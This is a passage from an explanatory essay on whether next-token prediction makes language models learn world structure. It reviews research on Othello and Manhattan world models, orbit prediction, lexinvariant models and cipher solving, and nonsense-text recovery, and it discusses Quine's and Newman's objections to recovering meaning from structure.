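Training a model also differs from finding the shortest code because prediction loss measures only the second part of the total. A network with spare capacity can therefore store a fact twice without increasing its loss. Sharing facts between languages does reduce the loss when one language covers a topic poorly, as with the German altitudes, but training may not find the shared solution. In *mOthello* (2024), networks learned one board game in several invented languages, and ordinary training didn't produce a common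 representation across all the languages. Adding anchor tokens, which the languages shared, helped.

### From perfect prediction to nearly perfect prediction

Steps 2 and 3 imply that a model must learn about the world to predict well. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proved a version of this claim for any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, such as a board game. If a model allows all the legal next moves and no others at every point in a game, it can generate all the legal games and no others. The proof is simple because a game is legal exactly when each of its moves is legal.

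The theorem does not hold if the predictions are only nearly right. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of the game Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A model that has learned nothing about the state of the board, and always gives each column a probability of 1/7, suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. If the players move at random, its prediction loss is also close to the best possible.

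Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, proved that minimising next-token loss in a recurrent neural network produces a model whose output is very hard to tell from real text, even over longer stretches. For any number k, no program of limited length that examines k consecutive tokens can distinguish the two, provided that the network is large enough. The required size grows only polynomially with k. The proof does not show how the model produces such text.

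### Othello

The best-known experiments on this question use Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares played, without the rules or any picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To test whether the model had memorised games, they trained another copy without the games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, and its error rate was still 0.02%.

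Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. A two-layer probe was wrong for 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. They also altered the activity to change the colour of one disc in the probe's output, and the model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is better evidence than the probe alone because it indicates that the model uses the information.

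Linear probes had failed when they classified discs as black or white, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) got them to work by classifying discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model's description of the board was simple, but researchers had first looked for a different one.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven kinds of language model. All seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time after training on the full set of random games. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the versions trained from scratch failed 2.8% to 5.5% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse at the game.

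### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues found a case in which a model predicts well without a coherent picture of the world. They trained models from scratch on New York taxi trips, each represented as a starting point, a destination and a series of turns. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Nearly all of the models' next turns were legal, and 97% of the routes produced by the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible.

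Two further tests gave a different result. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the driver has the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. The compression score is the share of cases in which the model treats the two routes alike. If two routes lead to different places, some continuations should be possible after only one of them. Distinction recall is the share of these continuations that the model identifies. Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to Li and colleagues' Othello models, one trained on random games and one on about 140,000 championship games.

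| Training data | Legal next step | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, shortest paths with varying traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The compression test is strict, because a single failure among 30 sampled continuations counts against the model. But the weakness also had practical effects. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half its turns replaced.

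Models trained on random behaviour did much better than those trained on purposeful behaviour. They also had more data, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the varying-traffic set was about 14 times the size of the shortest-path set and models trained on it scored no better. Random moves reach unusual parts of a city, or unusual positions in a game, that sensible drivers and good players avoid. People write ordinary text for a purpose, so in this respect it resembles championship games more than random ones.

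When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, the map contained impossible streets and flyovers. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) later examined the same model's internal activity and found what it calls a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. A model can therefore contain a good map and still use it inconsistently, so neither its behaviour nor its internal activity is enough on its own to judge what it has learned. The finding concerns the model that already scored best, so it isn't evidence that the models trained on shortest paths also contain a good map.

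Other researchers changed the training task. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression scores on the taxi data when models predict several turns ahead, and better handling of detours with a further change to the training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also trains networks to predict their own next internal state. The improvements from these changes suggest that predicting the next token is not enough to force a model to learn a coherent map.

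Vafa and colleagues found similar gaps in general-purpose models. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues determined the answer, but scored only 0.21 for compression. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to current models.

### Orbits with and without gravity

Physics raises the question of which description of the world a predictor needs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it on some examples of the gravitational force on a planet, had it predict the rest, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are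 the masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was the cosine of a cosine of a mass and did not include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when the predictor had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

The same paper returns to Othello, where its results suggest that models instead learn enough of the board to predict the next move. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places, yet the legal moves on the board it drew frequently matched those on the real one. It also tended to represent different boards similarly when they had the same legal moves.

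Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to the way coordinates were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the model had to learn which intervals were neighbours, and it learned this imperfectly. Liu and colleagues instead used plain numbers on a simplified version of the problem, and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the model could use.

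When the model was given 100 past positions, a linear probe could recover the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given two, the probe recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian, because Kepler described orbits as ellipses and Newton explained them by a force. The Keplerian model made better predictions because a long record of positions averages out the noise.

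Both descriptions are true of the planets, but the models with lower loss learned the ellipses, and getting a model to learn the force meant restricting it in a way that made its predictions worse. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the Newtonian version would work in situations unlike those in training, though they did not test this. "Must" is therefore too strong without a qualification. To predict well, a model has to learn the differences in the world that often change the next token in its training data, but it can neglect the others. *Learning is Forgetting; LLM Training As Lossy Compression* makes the related argument that full-sized language models retain only the information that serves their training objective.

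### How large the two parts are

We can roughly estimate how much there is to know about a language from how much its speakers learn. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated how many bits an adult English speaker has learned about the language itself.

| Component | Best guess, in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 375–1,500 |
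| Forms of words | 400,000 | 200,000–640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 12,000,000 | 553,809–40,000,000 |
| Frequencies of words | 80,000 | 40,000–120,000 |
| Grammar | 697 | 134–1,394 |
| Total | 12,481,447 | 794,318–40,762,894 |

The figure for meanings assumes 40,000 words, each placed in a 300-dimensional space using one bit per dimension. The lower bound assumes that the speaker already has 40,000 concepts and only has to learn which word goes with each concept. This is the city dictionary on a larger scale, and learning the pairings takes log₂(40,000!), or 553,809 bits.

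Judging by these figures, sharing concepts between real languages would probably save a learner many bits. If German words named the same 40,000 concepts as English words, an English speaker would need at most about 950,000 bits to learn the German forms and pair them with the concepts, compared with 12 million to learn the meanings again from scratch. The assumption that the concepts are identical is an idealisation, as the case of "blue" shows, and the 12 million bits include both convention and world structure.

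The grammar figure is surprisingly small. Mollica and Piantadosi took 111 textbook sentences that shared as little structure as possible and counted the ways to group the words in each. A three-word sentence has two possible groupings, so choosing the right one takes one bit, while an eleven-word sentence has 16,796 and takes 14 bits. This count leaves out much of what people call grammar, such as verb endings and agreement. Even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, it would still be far below the figure for words.

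Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, about 90,000 times the 1.5 megabytes that a person is estimated to store in learning a language. Networks don't store information very efficiently, and the human estimate leaves out some knowledge, such as which words tend to follow one another. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that a model of that size runs out of room after learning the conventions of English.

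### Grammar first, then common facts

Pan and colleagues' theory predicts the order in which a model learns. In their artificial source of text, each sentence expresses a fact in one of several wordings. The source either repeats an earlier fact, with a preference for those it has already used often, or introduces a new one, so a few facts are very common and the supply of rare ones never ends. They showed that the extra loss after N training sentences is at most about

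C₁ / N^(1−α) + C₂ / N

where the first term comes from facts, the second from grammar, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how quickly new facts appear. If α is 0.5, a hundred times as much text reduces the grammar term by a factor of 100 but the fact term by only 10. The result depends on the assumption that grammar is finite and knowledge is not. That is plausible, but it means that the theory partly assumes the order it predicts.

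Experiments with synthetic facts about individuals agreed with the theory on the role of frequency. Small models learned only the most common facts, and larger models gradually added rarer ones. Each model had a frequency cutoff, as in the city list. It failed to learn facts below that cutoff and gave made-up answers, even if those facts had appeared many times in training.

A model can therefore reach a fairly low loss by learning most of the grammar and only the most common facts. Sharing facts across languages may also have an advantage that the total number of bits doesn't reflect, because a fact too rare in German text for a model to learn may be common in English. A model that stored the fact once could use it in both languages. Experiments can test whether real models do this.

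## Recovering the words of ciphers and nonsense texts

In the city example, someone who had the north–south list in both languages could match the German names to the English ones without a dictionary. Something similar may hold for a whole language. A person who knows how English speakers use "milk" might work out that an unfamiliar symbol stands for milk from the symbols that appear around it. Several research groups have tested this on language models by removing the usual labels from a text but keeping the pattern of their use.

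### A language model without fixed symbols

Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, took the idea to its extreme. (They are a different group from the Huang and colleagues who compared compression with benchmark scores.) A lexinvariant language model gives a text the same probability after any one-to-one exchange of its symbols. If the symbols are letters, it gives "a big banana" the same probability as "e cop cekeke". The model can use only which symbols repeat and where.

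An ordinary model learns one embedding for each token and uses it in every text. Huang and colleagues instead drew a new random list of numbers for every token at the start of each training text. A token keeps its list throughout that text and gets another in the next one, so the network can't learn to recognize the letter "e" by its numbers. It also has to express its predictions using the same lists. Training otherwise works as usual, by lowering the prediction loss.

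A toy language shows how a lexinvariant model can predict anything. The language has two letters and only two texts, babbbb and ababab, which are equally common. An ordinary model that has learned the language can predict every letter except the first, so its total loss is one bit. Suppose the text is ababab. After "aba", a lexinvariant model still has two possibilities to consider. If the labels are the usual ones, the text is ababab and the next letter is b. If a and b have been exchanged, the original text is babbbb and the next letter is a. The model gives each letter a probability of 1/2, which adds a second bit of loss. The next letter is b, which rules out the exchange, and the model predicts the rest with certainty. Its total loss is two bits instead of one, and the extra bit comes from having to find out which of the two possible relabellings is in force.

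### The convergence theorem

The same accounting works for any language. Let p be the true probabilities of texts in a language with d tokens, which allow d! relabellings. The ideal lexinvariant model, p′, averages over all of them:

p′(text) = average of p(text with the relabelling undone), over all d! relabellings

The correct relabelling is one of the d! terms in this average, so p′ gives the text at least 1/d! of the probability that p gives it once the labels are right. Encoding the whole text with p′ therefore takes at most log₂(d!) more bits than encoding the correctly relabelled text with p, however long the text is. This limit is one bit for the two letters of the toy language, 88 bits for the 26 letters of English, and about 716 bits for a set of 128 characters. The same formula gives the number of bits needed for the dictionary of the 100 cities.

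Because the total is limited, the extra cost per token has to shrink as the text gets longer. Huang and colleagues proved a result of this kind for the predictions themselves. At each position, take the differences between the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, ignore their signs and add them up, which gives a gap between 0 and 2. With high probability, the average gap over the first T tokens is below ε (for any ε under 1/2) once

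T ≥ (d / ε⁴) × logarithmic factors

This holds for every language p. The length of text required grows roughly in proportion to the vocabulary size, and halving the permitted gap takes about 16 times as much text.

The proof treats each relabelling as an expert that predicts the next token as if that relabelling were correct. The model averages the experts' predictions. After each token, experts that had given it a high probability gain weight and the others lose it. If the leading experts disagree about the next token, that token reveals something about the relabelling, and this can't go on for long because there is a limited amount to learn about it. The model may never settle on a single relabelling, and there are some that no amount of text can rule out, but this uncertainty doesn't affect its predictions when the leading experts agree.

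The theorem makes the large assumption that the model already has p, which captures everything about how people use the language, and lacks only the key to the symbols. It therefore covers a reader of English who is given English in cipher, but not someone who finds a library in an unknown language and has to learn how that language works. No two real languages are exact relabellings of each other, although treating a foreign text as enciphered English is an old approach to translation.

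### What a trained lexinvariant model recovers

A real network has to learn the language as well as the method of working out the labels. Huang and colleagues trained a network with 150 million parameters on the Pile, a large open collection of English text and code, in stretches of 512 characters. They measured its perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, or the number of equally likely options that would be as hard to choose between. Near the end of a stretch, its perplexity was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model. At the start of the text, the gap between the two was nine times the ordinary model's perplexity.

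Huang and colleagues call the final figures almost comparable, but the difference looks larger in bits, since the lexinvariant model needed about 1.76 bits per character and the ordinary one needed 1.00. The theorem gives no guarantee at this length, because even for a gap of 1/2 the formula requires about 2,000 characters before the logarithmic factors are included. The experiment is separate evidence that the method works on texts much shorter than the proof requires.

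With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the two models' perplexities converged much more slowly. Specifying the key can take up to log₂(32,000!), or about 433,000 bits, while 512 tokens at 15 bits each carry at most 7,680 bits. Most of the vocabulary never appears in so short a text. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network mainly learned tokens that recur even in a short text, such as punctuation and articles. With both kinds of vocabulary, progress was faster on computer code than on Wikipedia, probably because code has a more rigid structure.

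A substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another throughout a text, is a relabelling. A lexinvariant model therefore handles enciphered English just as it handles plain English, without naming any letters. To test whether the model's internal activity contained the key, Huang and colleagues trained a two-layer probe to identify the real character behind each symbol, then took a majority vote of its predictions within windows of 100 characters. In the last window, the recovered keys had an average precision of 99.6% over 1,000 texts. Because the probe was trained on the correct answers, it supplied the names of the letters, using the model's information about each symbol's role in the text.

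The probe can also track how the network's uncertainty changes over a text. In one passage, z stood for b. When a man was carrying "a zat", the probe spread its probability mainly over b, h, c and m, all of which make English words. Near the end of the passage, after the zat had flown "zackward", the probe had settled on b.

Recovering exchanged letters probably depends little on the structure of the world. Exchanging the letters leaves the patterns of English spelling intact, including the u after q and the very common three-letter word "the". These patterns are conventions by the replacement test, and they may well be enough to break the cipher. The model with 32,000 tokens gives a better test of meaning, because there whole words lose their identity. Huang and colleagues gave it a short story in simple English about a café, then asked which of four words named a drink. The model answered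 "coffee", which had appeared only once in the story. This is a single example, built for the purpose, and guessing among the four words would succeed a quarter of the time.

A model without fixed symbols may have learned that Paris is in France, but it can't use the fact until it has worked out which symbol stands for Paris. Huang and colleagues say this makes lexinvariant models unsuitable for most practical tasks. These models do better than ordinary ones at looking up arbitrary symbols in a table supplied with the question. Across two such tasks, they were about four times as accurate on average.

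### Solving ciphers in known and unknown languages

The same arithmetic gives the minimum amount of text needed to solve a substitution cipher. A random letter carries 4.7 bits, and a letter of English carries about 1.3 at Shannon's upper bound, so each enciphered letter supplies about 3.4 bits of evidence about the key. The key holds 88 bits, so determining it takes at least about 26 letters.

Shen and Smith (2025), in *ALICE*, trained a network specifically to solve such puzzles, using English quotations paired with enciphered versions. Its results fit this estimate. It often made five or more errors on texts of under 30 characters, but at most one error in over 90% of texts of about 75 characters, and none in roughly 95% of texts of about 150. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to rearrange the alphabet, yet a network trained on only 1,500 of them could solve new ones, though 1,000 had not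 been enough. Early layers of the network relied more on letter frequencies and later ones put together words, which is much like the order in which a person would work.

Both systems had trained on large amounts of text in the language behind the cipher. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) enciphered texts in Hindi, French, Turkish, Telugu and Polish. They didn't tell OpenAI's GPT-5.1 which language each text was in, and asked it to guess the language and the cipher method, undo the cipher and translate the result into English. Across 150 texts, the model failed almost completely. It kept guessing English for four of the languages, and its reconstructions scored below 5 BLEU in all five.

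However, GPT-5.1 often guessed Polish correctly, and its reconstructions were no better when it did, so not knowing the language's name was not the only obstacle. The model had surely read a lot of French and Polish, but it had no practice in searching for a key, and the texts were short. Bafna and colleagues allow that more text, better instructions or suitable training could change the result, and later models may also do better. For now, the experiment suggests that a model can know a language well and still be unable to recognise it under new labels.

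### Passages made of nonsense words

Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" sets invented words in ordinary English grammar, so readers can tell that "slithy toves" are things of some kind even if they can't picture them. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) similarly replaced the content words of ordinary prose with nonsense, but kept function words such as "the" and "if" and endings such as "-ed". They then asked language models to translate the result into normal English.

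"He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could mean almost anything out of context. Given a paragraph of similar nonsense containing the sentence, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair". The original sentence, from an unpublished text, was "He dragged a second chair".

Their longer examples include an explanation of federal law, an ESPN football report and a Reddit post about Dutch bacon. The legal passage begins "In the Staught Splunk, sprarb phlaint has phlol over any bredge strith's phlaint". Google's Gemini recovered the principle that US federal law overrides state law, and the story of federal courts stopping a state from enforcing its own labeling rule. But it put the labels on cigarettes instead of medical devices, and it didn't identify the state as Massachusetts.

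A harsher version replaced every content word with "BLANK". Gemini again recovered the principle and chose cigarettes, but this time it named Massachusetts. The blanks don't indicate a particular state, so the name must have come from what the model had learned about American law.

The Reddit post is the most informative of the three because the translation kept much of its structure but wrongly changed its subject. The original writer apologises for a dumb question and asks whether people in the Netherlands eat raw *ontbijtspek*, a breakfast bacon used in sandwiches. In the translation, the writer makes a similar apology and asks whether MSG, a flavour enhancer used in stir-fries, is safe to eat in the United States. Both versions mention conflicting advice found online.

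Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas then restored one word, "Netherlands". The new translation was about whether *rookvlees*, a Dutch smoked beef sold with the sliced meats for sandwiches, was safe to eat straight from the packet. It was still the wrong meat, and the translation mentioned a Wikipedia article calling the product raw beef, whereas the original packet said to heat the bacon thoroughly. But restoring one word had changed the setting of the whole passage from an American kitchen to a Dutch one. The grammar and the repeated words had determined what kind of thing happened, but not what it happened to. The model needed to know something about Dutch food to infer smoked meat on bread from "Netherlands".

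### Surviving clues and remembered text

Because a few striking examples could be lucky, Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, also tested GPT-5.1 on 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction. They compared the embeddings of each original and its translation, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average was 0.59, versus 0.43 when they compared each translation with a random other passage of the same genre, so the translations captured something specific to their originals.

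Middling scores are hard to interpret. One sentence describes an old mare grazing in a sunny hillside pasture. Given the rest of the passage as context, the model produced a version that described a young person playing near a path, which scored 0.64. Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that a middling score can mean the right gist with wrong details or, more rarely, the reverse.

The models clearly remembered some of the passages. They recovered the opening of *Great Expectations* almost perfectly, scoring 0.99, and perfect recovery occurred only with texts from the training data. To test memory more directly, Lupyan and Yang compared nine published passages with unpublished student essays on the same subjects. The published passages scored 0.69 and the essays 0.61. The difference was not statistically significant, but nine pairs are too few to rule out a real advantage for published texts.

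One essay scored 0.92 even though the model could not have memorised it, while a Wikipedia extract on the same subject scored only 0.54. Having the text in training is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. The essay described a film whose hero is called Chow Mo-wan, and the model replaced "Wourge Phrear-gwurr" with "Chow". It can't have got that name from the nonsense, so it must have recognised the plot, and its memory of the film evidently helped.

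The other obvious explanation is that the passages still contain a lot of English. Lupyan and Yang tested this by removing different kinds of clue.

| Version of the passages | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Every content word replaced with "BLANK" | 0.592 |
| Standard nonsense words | 0.589 |
| Punctuation removed, except at the ends of sentences | 0.560 |
| Auxiliary verbs also replaced | 0.558 |
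| Auxiliary verbs and prepositions also replaced | 0.499 |
| Capital letters and numerals removed | 0.476 |

Capitals and numerals mattered most, and without them the score was not far above the 0.43 for unrelated passages. Both are useful clues because a capital within a sentence usually marks a name, and a number keeps its value even when the words around it change. Passages with a higher share of function words were also easier to recover. Recovery therefore depends heavily on the surviving clues, as Lupyan and Yang argue. They say such clues narrow down the meaning far more than linguists had supposed.

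Replacing every nonsense word with "BLANK" made no difference on average, although it hides which words are repeated. A lexinvariant model can use only repetition, so the two experiments test largely different abilities. In the nonsense passages, the models seem to rely more on the ordinary English around the missing words. They also recovered some words much better than others. They recovered common words such as "think", "know" and "want" most reliably, and nouns were among the hardest.

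Models trained only to predict text could not do the task when asked. Models with further training to follow instructions did it badly, and only those also trained to reason at length before answering succeeded. The models probably still learned about English and the world by predicting text, then learned to apply that knowledge to a puzzle in the later training. The study doesn't settle this, because the models also differed in size.

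People are much worse at this than the best models, but they can do some of it. In an earlier experiment that Lupyan and Yang describe, adults read a 600-word children's story in which nonsense words had replaced some of the real ones. They read it once and couldn't look back at the text. Afterwards, 38% chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which had replaced "cricket". None of the people who answered the same questions without seeing the story chose it.

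### Parrots and patterns

Much of the argument about these results concerns the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021 for a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas think the nonsense passages are hard to reconcile with any sort of parroting. A critical essay, Cybernetic Forests' *Unreasonable Effectiveness*, defends the phrase. It argues that the legal passage keeps the structure of a well-known doctrine, which is enough to evoke the doctrine whatever the words are. It also argues more generally that the prompt already contains the meaning, because it comes from a human who knows the language, and that the model only transforms what it receives.

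This is a fair account of the legal passage, but it works less well for the Reddit post, which was too recent to be in the training data, according to the essay. The person who wrote the post did put a meaning into it, but the nonsense version no longer contained the connection between the Netherlands and sliced smoked meat, so the model had to supply it. The essay's question about how one arrangement of blanks can suggest a different meaning from another is stronger, since Lupyan and Yang say they have only the vaguest idea of the mechanism. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) provides a partial clue. It found that the neurons that mattered for processing English sentences overlapped substantially with those that mattered for the same sentences in nonsense words.

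Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tried to remove all the help that models get from familiar wording. They described invented languages to five models in plain English, with no example sentences, and chose rules that made the correct output unlike ordinary text. The outputs generally changed in the direction the rules required, and a few translations matched the answer key exactly. Performance varied greatly between models, and these are first results from a larger set of rules. The results count against the strong claim that models only reproduce surface patterns, but Zimmerman and colleagues do not take them as evidence of human-like understanding.

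A model can do all of this without separating convention from the structure of the world. In one of Lupyan and Yang's passages, the phrase "my wife and I" had become "my BLANK and I". Models filled the gap with "partner" or "spouse", and never with "friend" or "dog", though English grammar allows those too. In another passage, equally full of blanks, they filled the gap in the same phrase with "dog". The grammar of the phrase was the same each time, so the choice depended on what the rest of the text suggested about the situation. Lupyan and Yang infer that a system capable of this can't have "firewalls" between grammar, word meanings and general knowledge of the world.

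## What the pattern of use leaves undetermined

The convergence theorem for lexinvariant models allows relabellings that no amount of text can rule out. These don't make predictions worse, but they matter to anyone who wants to know which symbol corresponds to which word. The number of possible relabellings depends on how symmetrical the pattern of use is.

### Twelve towns on a ring road

Suppose twelve towns are evenly spaced along a circular road 120 km long. An English text and a German text both give the distance between every two towns, taking the shorter way round, but the English and German names have nothing in common. There are 12!, or about 479 million, ways to pair the names, and only 24 fit the distances. One English name can be paired with any of the twelve German names, and the others then follow in order, either clockwise or anticlockwise. The full dictionary takes 28.8 bits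 to specify, and the distances supply all but 4.6 of them.

If the reader already knows one pair of names, called an anchor, two matchings remain, because the other towns can still run in either direction. A second anchor usually settles the direction and leaves one matching. The exception is the town opposite the first anchor. It is 60 km away in both directions, so the reader could already identify it, and learning its name adds nothing.

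A symmetry of a structure is a rearrangement of its members that leaves every relation among them unchanged, such as moving every name one place clockwise. Combining a perfect matching with a symmetry gives another perfect matching, and any two perfect matchings differ by a symmetry. So if a perfect matching exists, it is unique only when the structure has no symmetry other than leaving everything in place. If there are other symmetries, anchors make the matching unique when each of those symmetries would move at least one anchor.

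Moving one town a kilometre along the road breaks the symmetry. Its distances to the other eleven become 9, 11, 19, 21 km and so on, all different. No other town has this set of distances, so the reader can identify the moved town, and then all the rest, without any anchors. But if the texts give distances only to the nearest ten kilometres, all 24 matchings are possible again.

An exact symmetry of a whole language would have to exchange words without changing any of the counts. "The" has no possible partner, since no other English word is as common. "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" are nearly interchangeable, but people write about Shrove Tuesday and Ash Wednesday. "Left" and "right" are not exact mirror images either, since most people are right-handed and "right" also means correct. The common words of a language probably have no exact symmetry. But if two rare words, such as the names of two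 beetles, appear only once, side by side in a list, there may be nothing in the text to show which is which.

Near-symmetries matter more in practice, because two real languages never match perfectly and a translator has to look for the best imperfect matching. A translator also has to match words for relations. The list of 100 cities from north to south has no symmetry, but a reader who doesn't know whether a German word means "north of" or "south of" could match the German list to the English one in reverse.

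Matching words to images gets easier with more concepts and with more known matches. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews work in which each concept had a distinctive pattern of similarities to the others, and matching became easier as the number of concepts grew. It also describes a study in which a simulated learner had to match two new words to two new images. The learner was right about 80% of the time when it had 21 known concepts to compare them with and about 90% of the time when it had 83, compared with 50% for guessing.

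Even a unique matching only connects one set of names to another. Someone who had matched the names of all twelve towns could translate every sentence about them without knowing where on Earth any of them was. Several well-known objections to learning meaning from text are more about connecting words to things than about matching words to words.

### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in 1960 that even a translator who can see the things being talked about may be unable to settle on one translation. In his example, a linguist studies a language that no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". To test the guess, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes when people agree. The linguist must first find out which of two replies, "Evet" and "Yok", means yes. To do this, the linguist repeats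 people's own remarks back to them and sees which reply usually follows, on the assumption that people usually agree with what they have said.

The rabbit case is harder, because people would agree to "gavagai" in exactly the same situations whether it meant a rabbit, a brief stage in a rabbit's life, or a part of a rabbit still attached to the rest. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at one of its parts. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but only after translating "the same". A linguist who translates it as "part of the same animal as" can keep translating "gavagai" as "rabbit part".

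Quine concluded that translation, meaning and reference are all indeterminate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that this means there is no fact about which translation is correct, not just that the linguist can't discover it. According to Dolan (1967), the evidence does constrain translation manuals, but so loosely that conflicting manuals always fit it.

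Quine also put the thesis in terms of symmetry. He held that one could exchange the sentences of a speaker's language for others that are not equivalent to them, and leave everything the speaker is disposed to say unchanged. Sentences closely tied to what people can see would be the hardest to exchange, so they would limit how the rest could be exchanged.

Quine's argument doesn't count against learning the structure of the world, because his alternative translations agree about where and when there are rabbits. It counts against the idea of a single correct translation, but much less against useful translation. Quine accepted that the whole sentence "Gavagai" means that a rabbit is there, and doubted only that we can settle what the word within it refers to. A method that matches words by how often they occur and which words appear near them would also match "gavagai" with "rabbit" rather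 than "undetached rabbit part", which English speakers hardly ever say. Quine would reply that this assumes the other people are enough like us to have a short word for rabbits. That assumption seems reasonable, and his remaining doubt about reference applies to people as much as to machines.

### Newman's eggs and Lewis's natural properties

The mathematician Max Newman had raised a more basic difficulty three decades earlier. Bertrand Russell had argued that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that we would then know almost nothing about that world. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members so that two members of the first are related exactly when their partners in the second are. Newman's example is a group of people and a diagram with a dot for each person and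 a line between acquaintances. The group and the diagram have the same structure, even though knowing someone is nothing like being joined by a line.

By this definition, a dozen eggs can have the structure of the ring road if we write the name of a different town on each egg and call two eggs neighbours when their towns are neighbours. The same method can give the eggs any other structure that twelve things can have. So the claim that the world has a certain structure under some relation or other means only that the world contains the right number of things.

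An obvious answer is that "neighbouring" eggs aren't really related. In reply, Newman imagined four events named a, α, β and γ, in a structure that links a to each of the others and has no other links. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" produces this structure. That relation is real but trivial. To exclude it, we would have to count only important relations, and Newman thought it absurd to make importance a basic feature of the world.

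David Lewis later accepted something close to what Newman rejected. He held that some properties and relations are more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things, and that words refer to the most natural candidates that fit the way people use them. Ramidi and Scharp give an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald that anyone has seen so far is both green and grue, but on Lewis's view "green" means green because that is the more natural property.

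A preference for short codes has some of the same effect, since a rule about distance takes less space than a list of which egg goes with which. But what counts as short depends on the starting vocabulary. Goodman pointed out that someone who began with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need the longer definition for "green". Lewis could answer that our vocabulary picks out more natural properties. But a compressor's preferences come from its design and data, and may or may not match those properties.

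Newman's objection applies only when nobody has specified the relation. He said that statements about structure are important when they concern a definite relation. Researchers who test whether a model has learned a map choose the relation in advance (distance on the ground) and know which name belongs to which city, so a good match is informative. Matching English words to German ones also relies on a definite relation, how often words occur together. The objection therefore counts against the idea that structure alone can tie words to things, but not against learning world structure or against translation.

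In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply a related problem to the internal states of models. Suppose a state usually becomes active when a system is shown a dog, but also when it is shown a horse in poor light. The state could stand for dogs, in which case its response to the horse is a mistake, or for anything that is either a dog or a badly lit horse, in which case it isn't. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Correlations can't solve it, and neither can finding a similar state in a second model. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state. The Othello experiment began to do this by altering one disc in a model's internal board, which changed the moves the model predicted.

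### The octopus

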